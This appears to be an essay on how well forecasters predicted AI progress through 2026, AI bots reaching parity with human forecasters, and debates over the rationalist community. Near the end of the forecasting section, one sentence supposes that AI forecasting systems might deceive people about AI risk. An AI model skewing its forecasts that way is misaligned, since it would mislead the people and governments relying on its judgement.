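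Todd was one of those who underestimated AI's progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. That was more bullish than most of his forecasting panel. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed that in July.

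The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given a 7 per cent chance of AI solving a Millennium-level problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted AI's progress in maths, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

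Todd has explained two errors in his forecasts, one of which looked like good Bayesian practice. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. They follow a curve on which going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a small early gain can be a sign of a large one to come. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

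Other forecasters did much better on some of the same material. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The forecasters were also close on a programming test, but they underestimated progress on the hacking test Cybench by 20 percentage points. And Todd's misses aren't independent. If AI in general improves faster than people expect, they will be wrong about maths, coding and revenue at once, so many errors may have the same cause.

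Even so, a good record on elections and wars did not make people good at predicting AI, and a superforecaster's low estimate of the risk of catastrophe deserves less deference than it would have had in 2024. The estimate may still be right, because the forecasts that failed were about how capable AI would become and how much money it would make, and someone could have got all of those right and still thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

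### AI as a forecaster

AI now forecasts about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. On its scale, zero means a tie and a negative score means the bots lost. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026 (Ben Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −0.26 that summer, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. However, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

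Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he later changed his mind. When de Neufville (2026) published *Tetlock Among the Machines* in August, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. By then he had been working with an AI forecasting company.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute judged that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, under severe time pressure, and the AI systems are answering different ones, so the comparison depends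 on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus team contest, where bots and professionals compete directly.

None of this yet gives anyone a trustworthy probability of catastrophe. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and says researchers now need to learn how its performance declines on other kinds. One kind is the conditional question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The most useful questions about AI risk have that form, because a government wants to know how much a particular law would reduce the danger. The forecasting systems are also AI themselves, so people who fear that AI might deceive them have reason to be wary of its forecasts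 about AI risk.

### Chivers' defence of the rationalists

Chivers' fullest defence of the community came in February 2021, after the New York Times published a long article about Slate Star Codex. The reporter, Cade Metz, had first described it to Alexander as a piece about how well the rationalists had predicted the course of the Covid pandemic. Chivers had himself spoken to Metz and assured Alexander that he expected a good-faith article. Metz then said he would print Alexander's real name, and Alexander took the blog down because he thought being named would endanger his relationships with his patients.

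When the article came out, Chivers (2021) wrote in UnHerd that it came "perilously close to outright misrepresentation". He cited a passage saying that Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, who proposed a link between race and IQ. Chivers pointed out that Alexander's post agreed with Murray about whether poverty has a genetic component, and didn't mention race.

Chivers found it strange that anyone thought the rationalists were secret fascists. In a 2019 survey of the blog's readers, self-described liberals and social democrats outnumbered conservatives by eight to one, and there were only slightly more members of the "alt-right" than Marxists. He thought critics' real objection to Alexander was that he was persuasive. Most opinion writers cheer on their own side, but Alexander talks to left-wing readers in their own language and sometimes changes their minds, so committed partisans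 see him as a traitor.

Chivers conceded that a forum where people may politely argue for almost anything will attract views that aren't welcome elsewhere, and that "maybe radicalisation is a real problem" when ideas leave a small group of "nerdy weirdos" for the wider world. He also admitted, "nervously", that Alexander had persuaded him that sexist discrimination alone doesn't explain why so few women work in technology, and that average differences in interests are probably part of the reason. Alexander had moved him in a liberal direction too, by convincing him that trigger warnings are good.

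The survey is weaker evidence than Chivers suggests. The article claimed that the blog could lead some readers towards extreme views, and a survey taken on one date can't show how readers' views have changed. A few converts would also barely affect the results. His theory about traitors may explain why some critics were so angry, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more direct about the risk in *A grand anticlimax* (2021). He accepted that rationalism is a gateway to dangerous beliefs, in the sense that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but judged the benefit worth it. Chivers quoted this with apparent sympathy. Many other writers took Alexander's side, including Matthew Yglesias and Noah Smith. According to *The Framers and the Framed*, from The Scholar's Stage, Elizabeth Spiers made the most compelling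 case for the newspaper.

The first book had also pleased the community. Aaronson, in *Book Review*, called it "a triumph" and noted that Chivers had based it on in-person conversations with many of the leading figures, though Yudkowsky would apparently answer only technical questions, over Skype. Aaronson's praise is good evidence that Chivers described the ideas accurately, but weaker evidence that he uncovered whatever members might have preferred to keep quiet.

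### The criticisms of 2026

By 2026 the rationalists had far more influence and their critics were making more serious charges. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, published eight days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Ian Duncan (2026) accused the community of having "incubated salvation stories, abusive experiments, race science, and an affection for autocracy". The essay also traces the community's money and its route into government. Duncan thinks this history matters now because people who came out of the community are asking the public to trust them on AI. The subject also reached American political journalism, in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The writer admitted finding the AI safety debate hard to make sense of.

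Chivers' 2021 defence doesn't answer Duncan, because it concerned what a blog published and what its readers believed, not whether particular people abused one another. The community ranges from people who read a website in their lunch hour to people in the Bay Area who live and work together. The readers' mild politics don't clear the inner circle of abuse, and readers aren't guilty of abuse just because it happened there.

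How the community behaves is also a separate question from whether it is right about AI. Instrumental convergence is an argument about what follows from having a goal, and its soundness doesn't depend on the character of the people who believe it, so someone who rejects it has to find the faulty step.

The community's conduct and insularity do matter when the public has to rely on its judgement, as with probabilities. Suppose five people say they are worried, and each report is twice as likely if the danger is real. If they reached their views independently, a prior of 5 per cent rises to about 63 per cent. If they all got the idea from the same blog, their reports count as one, and the prior rises only to 9.5 per cent. Rationalists read the same writers and often know one another, so a hundred worried rationalists are much weaker evidence than a hundred worried strangers. And if Duncan is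 right that a group devoted to clear thinking missed or excused abuse among its own members, that is a reason to doubt its judgement in other matters where its loyalties are involved. Readers can check other claims, such as those about FrontierMath scores, without trusting the rationalists.
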